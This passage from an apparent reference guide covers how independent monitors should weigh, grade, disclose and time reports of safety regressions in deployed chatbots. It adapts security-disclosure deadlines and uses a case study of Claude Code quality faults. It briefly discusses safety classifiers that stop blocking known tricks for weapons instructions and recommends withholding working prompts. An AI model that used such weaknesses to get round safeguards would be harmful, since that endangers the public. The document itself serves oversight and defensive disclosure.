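- **Wait a week:** 0.6 × 0.9 × 3 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 8 ≈ 1.5

Waiting is better here because the replication will stop nearly all false reports and only a tenth of true ones. If the monitor is already 90% sure, it has less to gain from checking, and publishing now is slightly better:

| Probability that the regression is real | Publish now | Wait a week |
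|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5.0 | 0.4 |
| 60% | −0.8 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 2.4 |

With these losses, waiting is best when p is between about 13% and 85%. Below 13%, even a successful replication would leave too much doubt to justify publishing.

The length of the delay matters as much as the probability. If the monitor can get an equally good replication in a day and lose only 5% of the benefit, waiting gains 3.0 at a probability of 90% and is again better than publishing now. A monitor that can retest this quickly should usually do so before it publishes.

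Long delays are riskier because the provider may withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the test. Facchini found that providers promised zero to six months' notice of such changes, but did not give the promised notice in either of the two cases the study could check. A monitor should find out whether the model has a retirement date before planning a slow replication.

### Four grades of evidence

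A monitor can also choose how much to claim. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* (2026) argues that more false alarms are acceptable for cheap precautions, such as updating an alert to doctors, than for costly ones, such as reorganising health services. Similarly, wrongly reporting that a model's score fell on one test does less damage than wrongly reporting that a chatbot has become dangerous. F is smaller for the narrower claim, so weaker evidence can justify publishing it.

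The following four grades match claims to evidence. They are this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard.

| Grade | Evidence | What the monitor may say publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Change detected | Outputs differ between two dates by more than chance would explain | The outputs changed on this surface between these dates. The monitor doesn't know whether they got better or worse. |
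| Regression measured once | The score for a named behaviour fell significantly in one planned test | One test found a fall of this size, and nobody has repeated it yet. This is a signal, not an established regression. |
| Regression replicated | An independent test with new prompts also found the fall, and the monitor has ruled out faults in the grader and settings | This behaviour got worse on this surface between these dates, by about this much. The cause is unknown. |
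| Cause confirmed | The regression is replicated, and the provider's account or a controlled comparison identifies the change responsible | This behaviour got worse because of this change. |

A monitor can know the cause of a change without knowing whether the change did any harm. The hardware switch at the host Parasail, for example, is a confirmed cause, but the finding stays at the first grade. CCDH's published totals for GPT-5 and GPT-4o don't reach the second grade.

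The fourth grade is hard for an outsider to reach. The token-efficient method of Chauvin and colleagues found eight changes, and only one directly matched an entry in a public changelog. Two others affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. A third host, Together AI, had announced that it was redirecting requests for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1, so Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have done something similar. A monitor would have good reason to ask them, but Together AI's announcement doesn't confirm the cause of the changes on their services.

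When a monitor reports the size of a replicated fall in performance, it should use the figure from the replication. The monitor noticed the first result partly because it was large, so that result will tend to overstate the real change.

A finding of any grade applies to the dates of the tests. Facchini calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object". In that study, models gave more money to founders from elite universities in all 16 runs over 13 months, but the size of the advantage changed. The direction of a finding may therefore still be true after the published number is out of date.

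### Triggers for the provider's own disclosure

Providers face a similar question about when a change is important enough to disclose. Abraham and Bucknall argue that EU rules rely on terms such as "material change" without tying them to clear behavioural thresholds. They propose three kinds of trigger instead:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a benchmark suite, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Fully re-evaluate the model |
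| Drift | Outputs across a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, routing, tools, reasoning budget or similar parts | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

These triggers resemble the evidence grades, but a provider knows what it changed and must find out the effect, while a monitor sees the effect first. The drift trigger corresponds roughly to "change detected", and a fall in refusals that sets off the capability trigger would count as a "regression measured once".

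The proposal has no equivalent of "regression replicated" and probably doesn't need one, because a provider that re-evaluates a model unnecessarily wastes some money and time but accuses no one. The capability trigger covers changes in either direction, so a model that started refusing far more would also activate it.

A public log of component changes would make monitors' results much easier to interpret. Suppose a real regression occurs in 2% of all weeks, but in 20% of weeks when the provider logs a new classifier. If a model's safety score fell in one of those logged weeks, that single flagged result would have an 80% chance of being real, compared with 25% without the log.

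Abraham and Bucknall don't settle where the thresholds should be. They also want legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest, because disclosure duties are less useful if providers can forbid outsiders from checking.

### Severe harms and uncertain numbers

Critics of a high standard of evidence can point out that a chatbot's mistake about suicide may lead to a death, while a false report causes some embarrassment and lost business. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* makes a similar argument about earthquakes. An alert is useful only if the loss from taking protective action is smaller than the damage it could prevent, so users who can tolerate many false alerts should have a very low alert threshold.

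The publication rule already allows for this, because a more severe harm raises H and so lowers the probability needed to publish. But a severe harm doesn't always justify publishing at once. At a probability of 25%, publishing now is better than not publishing if H is more than three times F, but it is better than waiting a week for the replication described above only if H is at least nearly nine times F. An earthquake warning can't wait for confirmation because people have only seconds to shelter, but a monitor can usually wait unless the fault is severe and every day of delay exposes many people to it.

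H, F and p are all guesses, and a monitor shouldn't publish them as if it had measured them, because that would make a hunch look like mathematics. The rule is still useful because the decision often stays the same across a wide range of guesses. At 84%, after one independent replication, publishing is better than not publishing unless a false report would do more than about five times as much harm as a true one would do good. People who disagree about whether that ratio is one or three should still agree to publish.

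The rule is least helpful when a small change in a guess reverses the answer. The monitor should then look for better evidence on that guess, often by running more prompts. The rule also treats a regression as either real or not, but a fall of one percentage point does much less harm than a fall of thirty, so the monitor should estimate H for the size of fall it measured.

### Live dashboards

A monitor that publishes all its scores automatically doesn't have to decide whether to publish each finding. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a public dashboard that tracks 25 models, testing coding every four hours and reasoning and tool use daily. Its main alarm uses the Page-Hinkley test, which is related to the CUSUM chart, to compare each day's median score with the running average. Each model has separate detectors for coding, reasoning and tool use, and on 8 November 2026 none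 of the 75 detectors had fired.

A faster alarm runs two fixed prompts every hour. It goes off if the score over the last 6 or 24 hours is at least 12 points below the previous week's and the difference is significant at the 1% level. When the site replayed its records with an artificial drop in scores from 100 to 50, the alarm caught all 22 cases, with a median delay of four hours. Most safety regressions would be much smaller than this 50-point drop, and the site mainly measures whether models do their tasks correctly, so the alarm could easily miss a chatbot getting worse at handling self-harm.

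Dashboards have an advantage over occasional reports because they show the weeks without alarms as well as the alarms, so the monitor can't publish only the results that suit it. But the monitor still decides how much evidence is enough when it sets the alarm thresholds, and it publishes every false alarm that passes them. AI Stupid Level also runs a service that sends users' requests to different models, and by default it ranks models with a relevant open alarm below those without one. A provider can therefore lose business because of a false alarm before a person has checked it.

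*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* compared five common methods for detecting changes in a machine-learning system's input data, and found that false alarms depended on both the method and the amount of data. The population stability index, a popular method, often gave false alarms on small batches but did much better above about 200 samples. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss more real changes.

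For safety behaviours, a reasonable compromise is to show scores and their margins of error continuously, but announce a regression only after a retest on new prompts. Some readers will still draw conclusions from a dip in the graph, but the monitor won't have endorsed them.

### Do false alarms teach people to ignore warnings?

If repeated false alarms make people ignore later warnings, F should include the harm from ignoring true ones. Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect most closely for tornadoes, because about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, but their findings conflict.

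In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of severe weather about how they had responded. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action (p = 0.003). If the study measured the false-alarm ratio in percentage points, as seems likely, each extra ten points was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting. Yet people had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half the warnings in most areas were false. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, and counties may differ in other ways that affect behaviour.

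In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found, in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, that a county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. But the paper also cites the economists Simmons and Sutter, who examined casualties instead of survey answers and found that tornadoes were expected to kill 12% to 29% more people where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher.

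A single false alarm seems to do limited damage. In October 2024 Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards. Most were still motivated to follow earthquake alerts, although they were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. This was the country's first public earthquake alert, so the survey can't show how people would react to repeated false alarms.

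Frequent alarms also seem to slow responses to minor warnings more than to serious ones. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms from patient monitors in three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically responded to high-severity alarms in 11 seconds and to low-severity ones in 132. It took about five extra alarms an hour to slow the response to low-severity alarms by one second, and 128 to slow the response to high-severity alarms by as much. If a monitor announces every harmless change, its minor notices may therefore be the first that people stop reading.

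The explanation that comes with a warning probably matters too. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings*, write that false alarms generally don't reduce people's response if people understand the basis for the warning. They recommend public reviews afterwards. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) says that people lose faith fastest when they take each alert as a yes-or-no prediction, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of higher risk.

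None of these studies tested warnings about AI models, so a monitor can only guess how much credibility it would lose from a false alarm. If it published every flagged result under the 2% assumption, about three-quarters of its reports would be false, a share similar to that of tornado warnings. If it published only independently replicated results, about one in six would be false. People may forgive a weather service for frequent false alarms because sheltering takes little time and tornadoes are plainly dangerous. They have less reason to forgive an unfamiliar organisation that wrongly tells them a product they use every day has become unsafe.

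## How much notice to give the provider

A monitor with enough evidence to publish still has to choose a notice period, which is the time between telling the provider about a finding and publishing it. People who find security flaws in software have argued for decades about how long this period should be, and their rules are the best starting point for AI. But some of those rules depend on facts about software that aren't true of a chatbot.

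### The dispute over security flaws

A security vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers didn't intend. Someone who finds one can publish it immediately, let the company that makes the program (the vendor) choose the publication date, or give the vendor a deadline.

The case for publishing immediately is that attackers may already know about the flaw. Users who hear about it can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks, while users who don't hear about it can do nothing. Publication also puts pressure on a vendor that ignores private reports. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* accepts that researchers often feel they have no other way to make a vendor act. (CERT/CC is a US centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of flaws.)

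The case for letting the vendor decide is that publication reveals the flaw to every attacker at once, when users have no fix to install. Only the vendor knows how long it needs to write and test a fix, and a rushed fix may not work. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has seen several first attempts at a fix that were incomplete or created a new flaw.

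Google's researchers let vendors choose when a security flaw would be made public for more than a decade before they founded Project Zero. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The researchers concluded that vendors could work faster but had too little reason to. Project Zero therefore gives every vendor the same deadline and publishes the flaw when the deadline expires, whether or not there is a fix. This is a form of coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or a deadline.

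The deadlines seem to work. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85%) within Project Zero's 90-day deadline and another 238 within a short extension. Project Zero published only 60 (3%) without a fix. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years.

These figures come from Project Zero, which sets the deadlines, and they have no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports before reports that have no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other people's reports.

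### The rules at CERT/CC and Project Zero

CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The rule dates from CERT/CC (2000). It may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing an established standard. According to its guidance for vendors, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from when it first tries to contact the vendor, so a vendor can't delay publication by not answering.

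Project Zero's rule has two parts, which people call "90+30". The vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If it succeeds, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix. A vendor that promises a fix within 14 days of the deadline can get an extension. These are the results in four cases:

| When the vendor releases a fix | When Project Zero publishes the details |
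|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 |
| Day 85 | Day 115 |
| Day 100, as promised | Day 120 at the latest |
| No fix in sight on day 90 | Day 90 |

If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only 7 days. Google has made exceptions in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors from several manufacturers.

Since 29 July 2025, Project Zero has also announced the existence of each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. Willis, of Project Zero, explains that the announcement gives only the vendor, product, report date and deadline. It is meant for companies that build the vendor's code into their own products, because they often pass on fixes late. Willis accepts that it may bring "unwelcome noise" to vendors whose code nobody else builds on.

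The announcements also let outsiders see how long fixes take. According to Google Project Zero's tracker, by 3 November 2026 vendors had fixed 57 of the flaws the team reported that year. The median fix took 42 days, and only 19 took 30 days or less. Six more reports had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

### AI and the 90-day deadline

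A 90-day deadline assumes that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. In 2026 that became much harder to believe. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes three cases collected by the security researcher Himanshu Anand:

- Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop buy anything for nothing, and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks.
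- After the makers of React, a popular tool for building websites, released several security fixes, Anand used a language model to compare the old and new code. He had a working attack in 30 minutes. This once took experts days.
- The researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with the distributors of Linux to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared fixes. Other people had found the same kind of flaw independently, and they published it within hours. No distributor had a fix ready.

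Three cases can't show how often this happens, but Anthropic, which uses its own models to find flaws in other people's software, also reports that different finders are increasingly discovering the same ones. In Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company gives this as a reason for shortening its deadlines. Its other reason is that models can now help to write the fixes. The new deadlines apply to flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027:

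| | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaws that attackers are using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait between a fix and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Silence before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the people responsible for the software are making progress, and a further 7 days if attackers are using the flaw. The new deadlines don't cover flaws that AI found and no human has checked. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic hasn't said which deadline those get.

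Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes figures showing that, as of 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of fixes for 97. By 2 November, according to Anthropic, it had reported 5,087 and knew of fixes for 629. The share with a known fix had doubled to 12%, but the number without one had tripled to nearly 4,500. Many of these reports were recent, and some may be wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check.

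With a backlog this large, shorter deadlines could lead Anthropic to publish many more unfixed flaws. CERT/CC argues that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation and that a shorter deadline "won't realistically help". Anthropic answers that secrecy no longer protects users for 90 days. Both could be right, in which case the only real solution is faster repair. To speed up repair, the security expert Melissa Hathaway wants governments and vendors to coordinate fixes on a large scale and invest in automated repair (article abstract in Schneier, 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*).

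### What is different about a regression

Project Zero allows 30 days after a fix because users have to install it. When a provider repairs a chatbot on its own servers, everyone who uses it gets the repair without doing anything, so a monitor can publish as soon as it has confirmed that the repair works. But if the fault is in an open-weight model, hosts and individuals may be running their own copies and will need time to replace them. A business that has set its product to use one snapshot of a model will also need time to switch.

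Secrecy also protects users much less. An unpublished software flaw harms nobody until an attacker finds it, but a chatbot that handles self-harm badly may harm people every day, whether or not anyone knows about the problem. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning, the share that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. That is 15,000 people a week. If the chatbot used to leave out the crisis-line number for 10% of them and now leaves it out for 20%, then 1,500 more people don't get it during a 7-day notice period, and about 19,000 more don't get it during a 90-day one.

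Notice is still useful because the provider may be able to show that the finding is wrong. The publication rule from the last section can include this. Let c be the share of false alarms that the provider exposes during the notice period, and let H now be the benefit that is left when the period ends. The expected gain from publishing is then:

pH − (1 − p)(1 − c)F

Suppose one independent replication has made the monitor 84% sure. As before, F is 8 and H starts at 4. Suppose also that the provider can expose a quarter of false alarms within 3 days, half within 7, and 60% within 14 or more. An urgent finding loses a quarter of its original benefit each week, and a less urgent one loses a tenth:

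| Notice period | Urgent finding | Less urgent finding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 days | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 7 days | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 14 days | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 30 days | −0.5 | 1.4 |

These inputs are all guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend much on their exact values. A few days of notice does very little harm even when the finding is urgent, and it gives the provider a fair chance to respond. A month is too long whether or not the finding is urgent, because the provider will do most of its useful checking in the first week or two while the benefit keeps shrinking.

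The calculation also leaves out attackers. This is reasonable for most regressions, because an attacker can't exploit the news that a chatbot has stopped giving out a crisis-line number. But if a safety classifier has stopped blocking a known trick for getting weapons instructions, publishing that result would tell people which trick to use. This kind of regression should get a notice period closer to those for software flaws.

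The monitor should also publish less detail than Project Zero does in such a case. Project Zero releases sample attack code, arguing that attackers usually need to do a lot more work to use it. But anyone can copy and paste a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. CERT/CC's original policy is a better model. Government Technology reported in 2000 that the centre would publish flaws but not the code for exploiting them. A monitor can likewise publish the scores and a general description, and keep the working prompts private.

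Project Zero's early announcements would not work well for regressions either. All complex software has flaws, so the public learns almost nothing from hearing that someone has reported one in Windows. But announcing that a monitor has reported a problem with how a named chatbot handles self-harm would reveal most of the finding before the provider has had a chance to show that it is a false alarm. The monitor could instead announce how many reports it has open, without naming the providers or behaviours.

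A monitor should decide for itself how serious the harm is, and give its reasons. When Anthropic disagrees with a program's maintainers about how serious a flaw is, it generally accepts their view. This is reasonable for volunteers who know their own code, but an AI provider has a commercial interest in calling a regression minor, so a monitor should not copy this rule either.

### Checking the repair with held-back prompts

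A provider that receives a list of failed prompts may fix the chatbot's answers to those prompts and little else. This can happen even when the provider acts in good faith, because engineers naturally test a fix on the examples they have and stop when those pass.

To detect this, the monitor can divide its prompts at random before it contacts the provider, and share only one part. Suppose it has 600 prompts about self-harm and shares 300. When the provider announces a repair, the monitor runs all 600. If the chatbot answers 96% of the shared prompts well but only 82% of the others, the repair was too narrow. The standard error of this 14-point gap is:

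√(0.96 × 0.04 / 300 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 300) ≈ 0.025

The gap is more than five times its standard error, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. With 50 prompts in each part, the standard error would be about 6 points, and the same gap would be much less convincing.

The monitor has to choose at random which prompts to share and which to keep. If it shares its clearest examples and keeps the odd ones, the model will score better on the shared prompts even after a thorough repair.

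A provider that can identify the monitor's account can search its logs for every prompt the monitor has sent, so the safest prompts to hold back are ones the monitor has never run. These have no baseline score, but this check doesn't need one, because the prompts were divided at random and the held-back ones should be about as hard as the shared ones. The monitor can use them only once, because the check puts them in the logs too.

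### Sealing the evidence

Once the provider has repaired the fault, nobody else may be able to reproduce it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the difficulties of applying software disclosure rules to AI that runs on a company's servers. The provider could then suggest that the monitor invented or altered its results. The monitor can partly answer this charge by sealing its evidence with a hash before contacting the provider.

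A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and it isn't practical to work backwards from the string to the file. The monitor can therefore publish the hash without revealing the finding. When it later publishes the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one published earlier.

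Anthropic already does this for the software flaws it finds. Its *About this dashboard* explains that the company puts the details of each flaw, including the steps to reproduce it, into a file in a standard format, publishes the file's hash in a public ledger, and reveals the file when the disclosure period ends. The file includes only a hash of the sample attack, not the attack itself, so Anthropic can publish the file without publishing the attack and still prove later which attack it had.

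The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. The hash proves that the file hasn't changed since someone outside Anthropic saw the hash, but not that the file existed on the date Anthropic gives. A monitor should avoid this weakness by getting its date from someone it doesn't control.

For a regression, the procedure could run like this:

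1. Put the full answers from both dates into one file, with the prompts, scores, settings, model identifiers and times.
2. Put any dangerous prompts and answers, and any prompts that the provider shouldn't see yet, into separate files. Include only the hashes of these files in the main one.
3. Add a long random string to each file. Without it, someone could guess the contents of a short file, such as a single prompt, and confirm the guess by computing its hash.
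4. Compute the hash of the main file and lodge it with an independent time-stamping service, or post it on a site that records the date and doesn't allow edits.
5. Tell the provider about the finding, and include the hash in the message.
6. Release the main file when the notice period ends, and the held-back prompts after checking the repair.

A hash can't prove that the answers came from the chatbot, because a dishonest monitor could seal invented ones. An independent replication is much better evidence that they're real. A hash also doesn't stop a monitor from sealing twenty tests and revealing only the one that found a regression. To guard against this, the monitor can seal every week's results, including those that show no regression, and eventually publish them all.

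### AI flaw reports

Providers have been slow to set up a clear way to receive these findings. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed extending the system for disclosing software flaws to AI faults unrelated to security. In 2025, 34 authors developed the idea, and two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

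The plan includes a standard form, the AI Flaw Report, which records the system, the times, a description of the fault, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. For faults in a model's answers, Longpre and Appel also recommend statistics on how often the bad answers appear. A monitor reporting a regression would need to give those statistics for both dates being compared, along with the model identifier and surface for each.

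A proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports of faults, pass them to every company affected and, after a delay, inform the public. For sensitive faults, the centre would set the delay and handle requests to extend it. This is attractive because it would take the decision away from the monitor and the provider, who each have an interest in the outcome. But the centre would have to work quickly. If it took two weeks to assess a report about self-harm, the assessment alone would take longer than the notice period should last.

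Longpre, Zhu and colleagues later built a working version of the form, called FLARE-AI, after surveying twelve existing systems for reporting AI faults. Only three of the systems let people report anonymously, and they found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same fault. The organisations that receive reports said they need to know whether the reporter plans to publish soon, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include this question. A monitor should therefore put its publication date in the first message, even if the form has no box for it.

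Some official channels also exclude the faults that monitors are most likely to find. Many companies' bug bounty programmes cover only security problems and send complaints about harmful answers elsewhere. OpenAI, for instance, has one form for security flaws and another for content. A monitor that uses the wrong form may lose several days of a short notice period.

FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of fault. It has six required questions and up to thirty in total. Users can send the resulting report to several developers, public agencies and databases at once, or download it and send it themselves. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, one possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose staff can arrange disclosure with all the affected companies.

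*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the system at its launch on 1 July 2026 as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues list the system's effect on reporting rates and coordination as a question for future research. Until more organisations join, a monitor that has found a regression should also contact the provider directly.

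### Faults that several providers share

A fault can affect several providers at once, for example when they serve the same open-weight model or use the same safety classifier. Each provider then needs time to check its own system, which is a reason for longer notice. But telling more companies makes a leak more likely. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen leaks and slower fixes when it shared them.

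CERT/CC often informs vendors whose products turn out not to have the flaw. For a fault that several providers share, this is fairer than telling only one, which could repair its chatbot quietly and look better than its competitors on the day of publication. The monitor should tell all the providers it has tested on the same day, with the same publication date. If one of them publishes early, the others lose the benefit of secrecy, so the monitor should publish too.

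### Suggested notice periods

A monitor can save time by contacting the provider while a second team is still replicating the result, so that the provider's check and the replication happen in the same week. The provider might change the model before the second team finishes, so the monitor should first seal its evidence and, if it can, let the second team collect its answers from the model. The monitor should also tell the provider that the finding is still only a signal, and withdraw the report if the replication fails.

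The notice period should start with the first attempt to reach the provider, as it does at CERT/CC, and should not be extended because the provider hasn't replied. RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy*, for example, sets a 14-day limit for a first reply because, in the firm's experience, vendors who haven't answered by then rarely do.

If the provider fixes the model during the notice period, the monitor should still publish, and do so earlier than planned. People who used the chatbot while it was faulty still have a reason to know about the fault, and the monitor can credit the provider for acting quickly.

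No established standard sets notice periods for AI regressions. The periods below adapt the security rules to account for the differences described above. They apply if the evidence is already good enough to publish, or will be by the end of the period.

| Case | Suggested notice | Reason | Shorten if | Extend if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing serious harm, such as worse answers to suicidal users | 1 to 3 days | People are at risk every day, and secrecy doesn't protect them | The provider confirms the fault, or someone has already been hurt | The provider gives specific evidence of a test error, or will finish a repair within 7 days of the report |
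| Ordinary regression, such as more flattery | 7 days | The provider can do most of its checking in a week, and delay does limited harm | The provider confirms or repairs the fault, or the news is already public | The provider is sharing useful data and needs up to 7 more days |
| Exploitable weakness, such as a safeguard that no longer blocks a known trick | 30 days, with the working prompts kept private afterwards | Publication could help attackers before the provider has a fix | People are already using the weakness (7 days), or the provider has repaired it everywhere | The provider is making progress and needs up to 14 more days |
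| Fault shared by several providers | 14 days, or 45 if attackers could exploit it, with one date for all | Each provider has to check its own system | The finding leaks, all the providers finish early, or the harm is serious and ongoing (3 days) | A provider learned of the fault late, or people who run their own copies need time to replace them |

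## What providers reply, and whom to tell next

By Bayes' rule, a provider's reply should change the monitor's mind about a reported regression only if the provider would be more or less likely to give that reply to a real regression than to a false alarm.

Suppose an independent replication has made the monitor 84% sure that the model got worse, and the monitor gives the provider seven days' notice. The middle columns below are guesses at how often a provider would give each reply, using the earlier assumption that providers can expose half of false alarms within a week.

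| Reply within seven days | If the regression is real | If it is a false alarm | Probability that it is real, after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence or a refusal to comment | 50% | 29% | 90% |
| Denial without details | 20% | 20% | 84% |
| A specific test error, which the monitor confirms | 2% | 50% | 17% |
| Confirmation | 28% | 1% | 99% |

If the provider doesn't reply, the monitor can be about 90% sure that the model got worse, up from 84%. This assumes that providers stay silent 50% of the time when the model did get worse and 29% of the time when it didn't, which gives (0.84 × 0.50) / (0.84 × 0.50 + 0.16 × 0.29) ≈ 0.42 / 0.466 ≈ 90%. In the earlier example, the monitor needed to be only 67% sure before publishing. On these guesses, the monitor should hold back only if the provider points to a specific error that the monitor can check.

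### Silence, refusals and denials

Chauvin and colleagues asked several companies in June and July 2025 about suspected changes to the companies' APIs. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. These four companies account for 23 of the 37 suspected changes in the published tracking.

The researchers asked only whether something had changed, a much milder question than whether a chatbot had become dangerous, and still learned almost nothing. If a company ignores nearly everyone who writes to it, its silence is weaker evidence than the 90% in the table suggests. Nebius's answer makes a change more plausible in general, but it doesn't confirm any particular one.

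If a provider doesn't reply, the monitor should try a second address early in the notice period, in case the first message didn't arrive. A refusal to comment shows that the message arrived. Neither silence nor a refusal is an admission, and neither should change the publication date.

A denial is useful if it contains something to check. In March 2026 CCDH and CNN published a study of how chatbots responded to users who posed as teenagers planning violence, and OpenAI called it "flawed and misleading". Those words don't identify a wrong verdict, an outdated version or a faulty setting, so by themselves they should hardly affect anyone's confidence in the study. A monitor that gets such a reply can ask which answers the provider thinks it misjudged, and what the provider's own tests found on the same dates. If the provider gives a specific objection, the monitor should test it before publishing.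 Otherwise it can publish its evidence along with the denial.

A provider may object that the monitor tested the wrong product. This objection is specific and often partly right, as it was when OpenAI answered CCDH's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o. The monitor should then run its prompts on the product the provider names. If the fault appears there too, the finding is stronger. If it doesn't, or if the monitor has no baseline for that product, the monitor should limit its claim to the product it originally tested.

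Some providers may offer to show internal data if the monitor signs a confidentiality agreement. This can be worth accepting, because internal logs might settle the matter in an hour. But the agreement must leave the monitor free to publish its own results on its own date, or the provider could delay publication indefinitely.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Even an honest provider can fail to find a real fault. In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints that its programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* eventually traced them to three changes in the software around the model:

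| Introduced | Change | Result | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses made the tool seem frozen | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | The tool began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that they would resume faster | A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
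| 16 April | A new system prompt instruction limited the text between actions to 25 words, and most final answers to 100 | Claude wrote worse code | 20 April |

The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. According to Anthropic, they did not affect the API.

The three faults affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. By Anthropic's dates, one fault was active for 22 days, then two at once for 12 days, then one for 3 days. None was active for the next six days, and then the last one arrived. A monitor that retested on 13 April would have found the product working normally, and might have withdrawn a correct finding.

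At first Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. Its staff didn't reproduce the problem in their own use of the tool or in internal tests. Many employees were using a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug of 26 March harder to see. One of them hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. The bug had already got past several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause once it was looking for it.

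The length limit had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

If a monitor had written to Anthropic in March, the company could have truthfully replied that it couldn't reproduce the problem. That reply would be a reason to compare methods, but it shouldn't delay publication of a finding that a second team has replicated. The monitor can ask whether the provider's staff tested the public build, with the default settings, in sessions as long as a real user's.

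A monitor's own tests could easily have missed these faults too. A script that sends one question after another never leaves a session idle for an hour, and a test through the API would probably have missed all three faults. To catch faults like these, a monitor has to use the product roughly as customers do, including pausing between questions.

The people who complained were right that quality had fallen, but any who blamed the model itself were wrong. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely, drew the same conclusion from Anthropic's account. That account is the only evidence about the causes, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying that its models and API were sound. But Anthropic also admits several embarrassing mistakes, which makes its account more believable.

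Suppose a monitor had reported that Claude Code, with its default settings, solved fewer programming tasks in late March than in February. Anthropic's explanation would have supported that finding but contradicted a report that Anthropic had secretly weakened its Opus 4.6 model.

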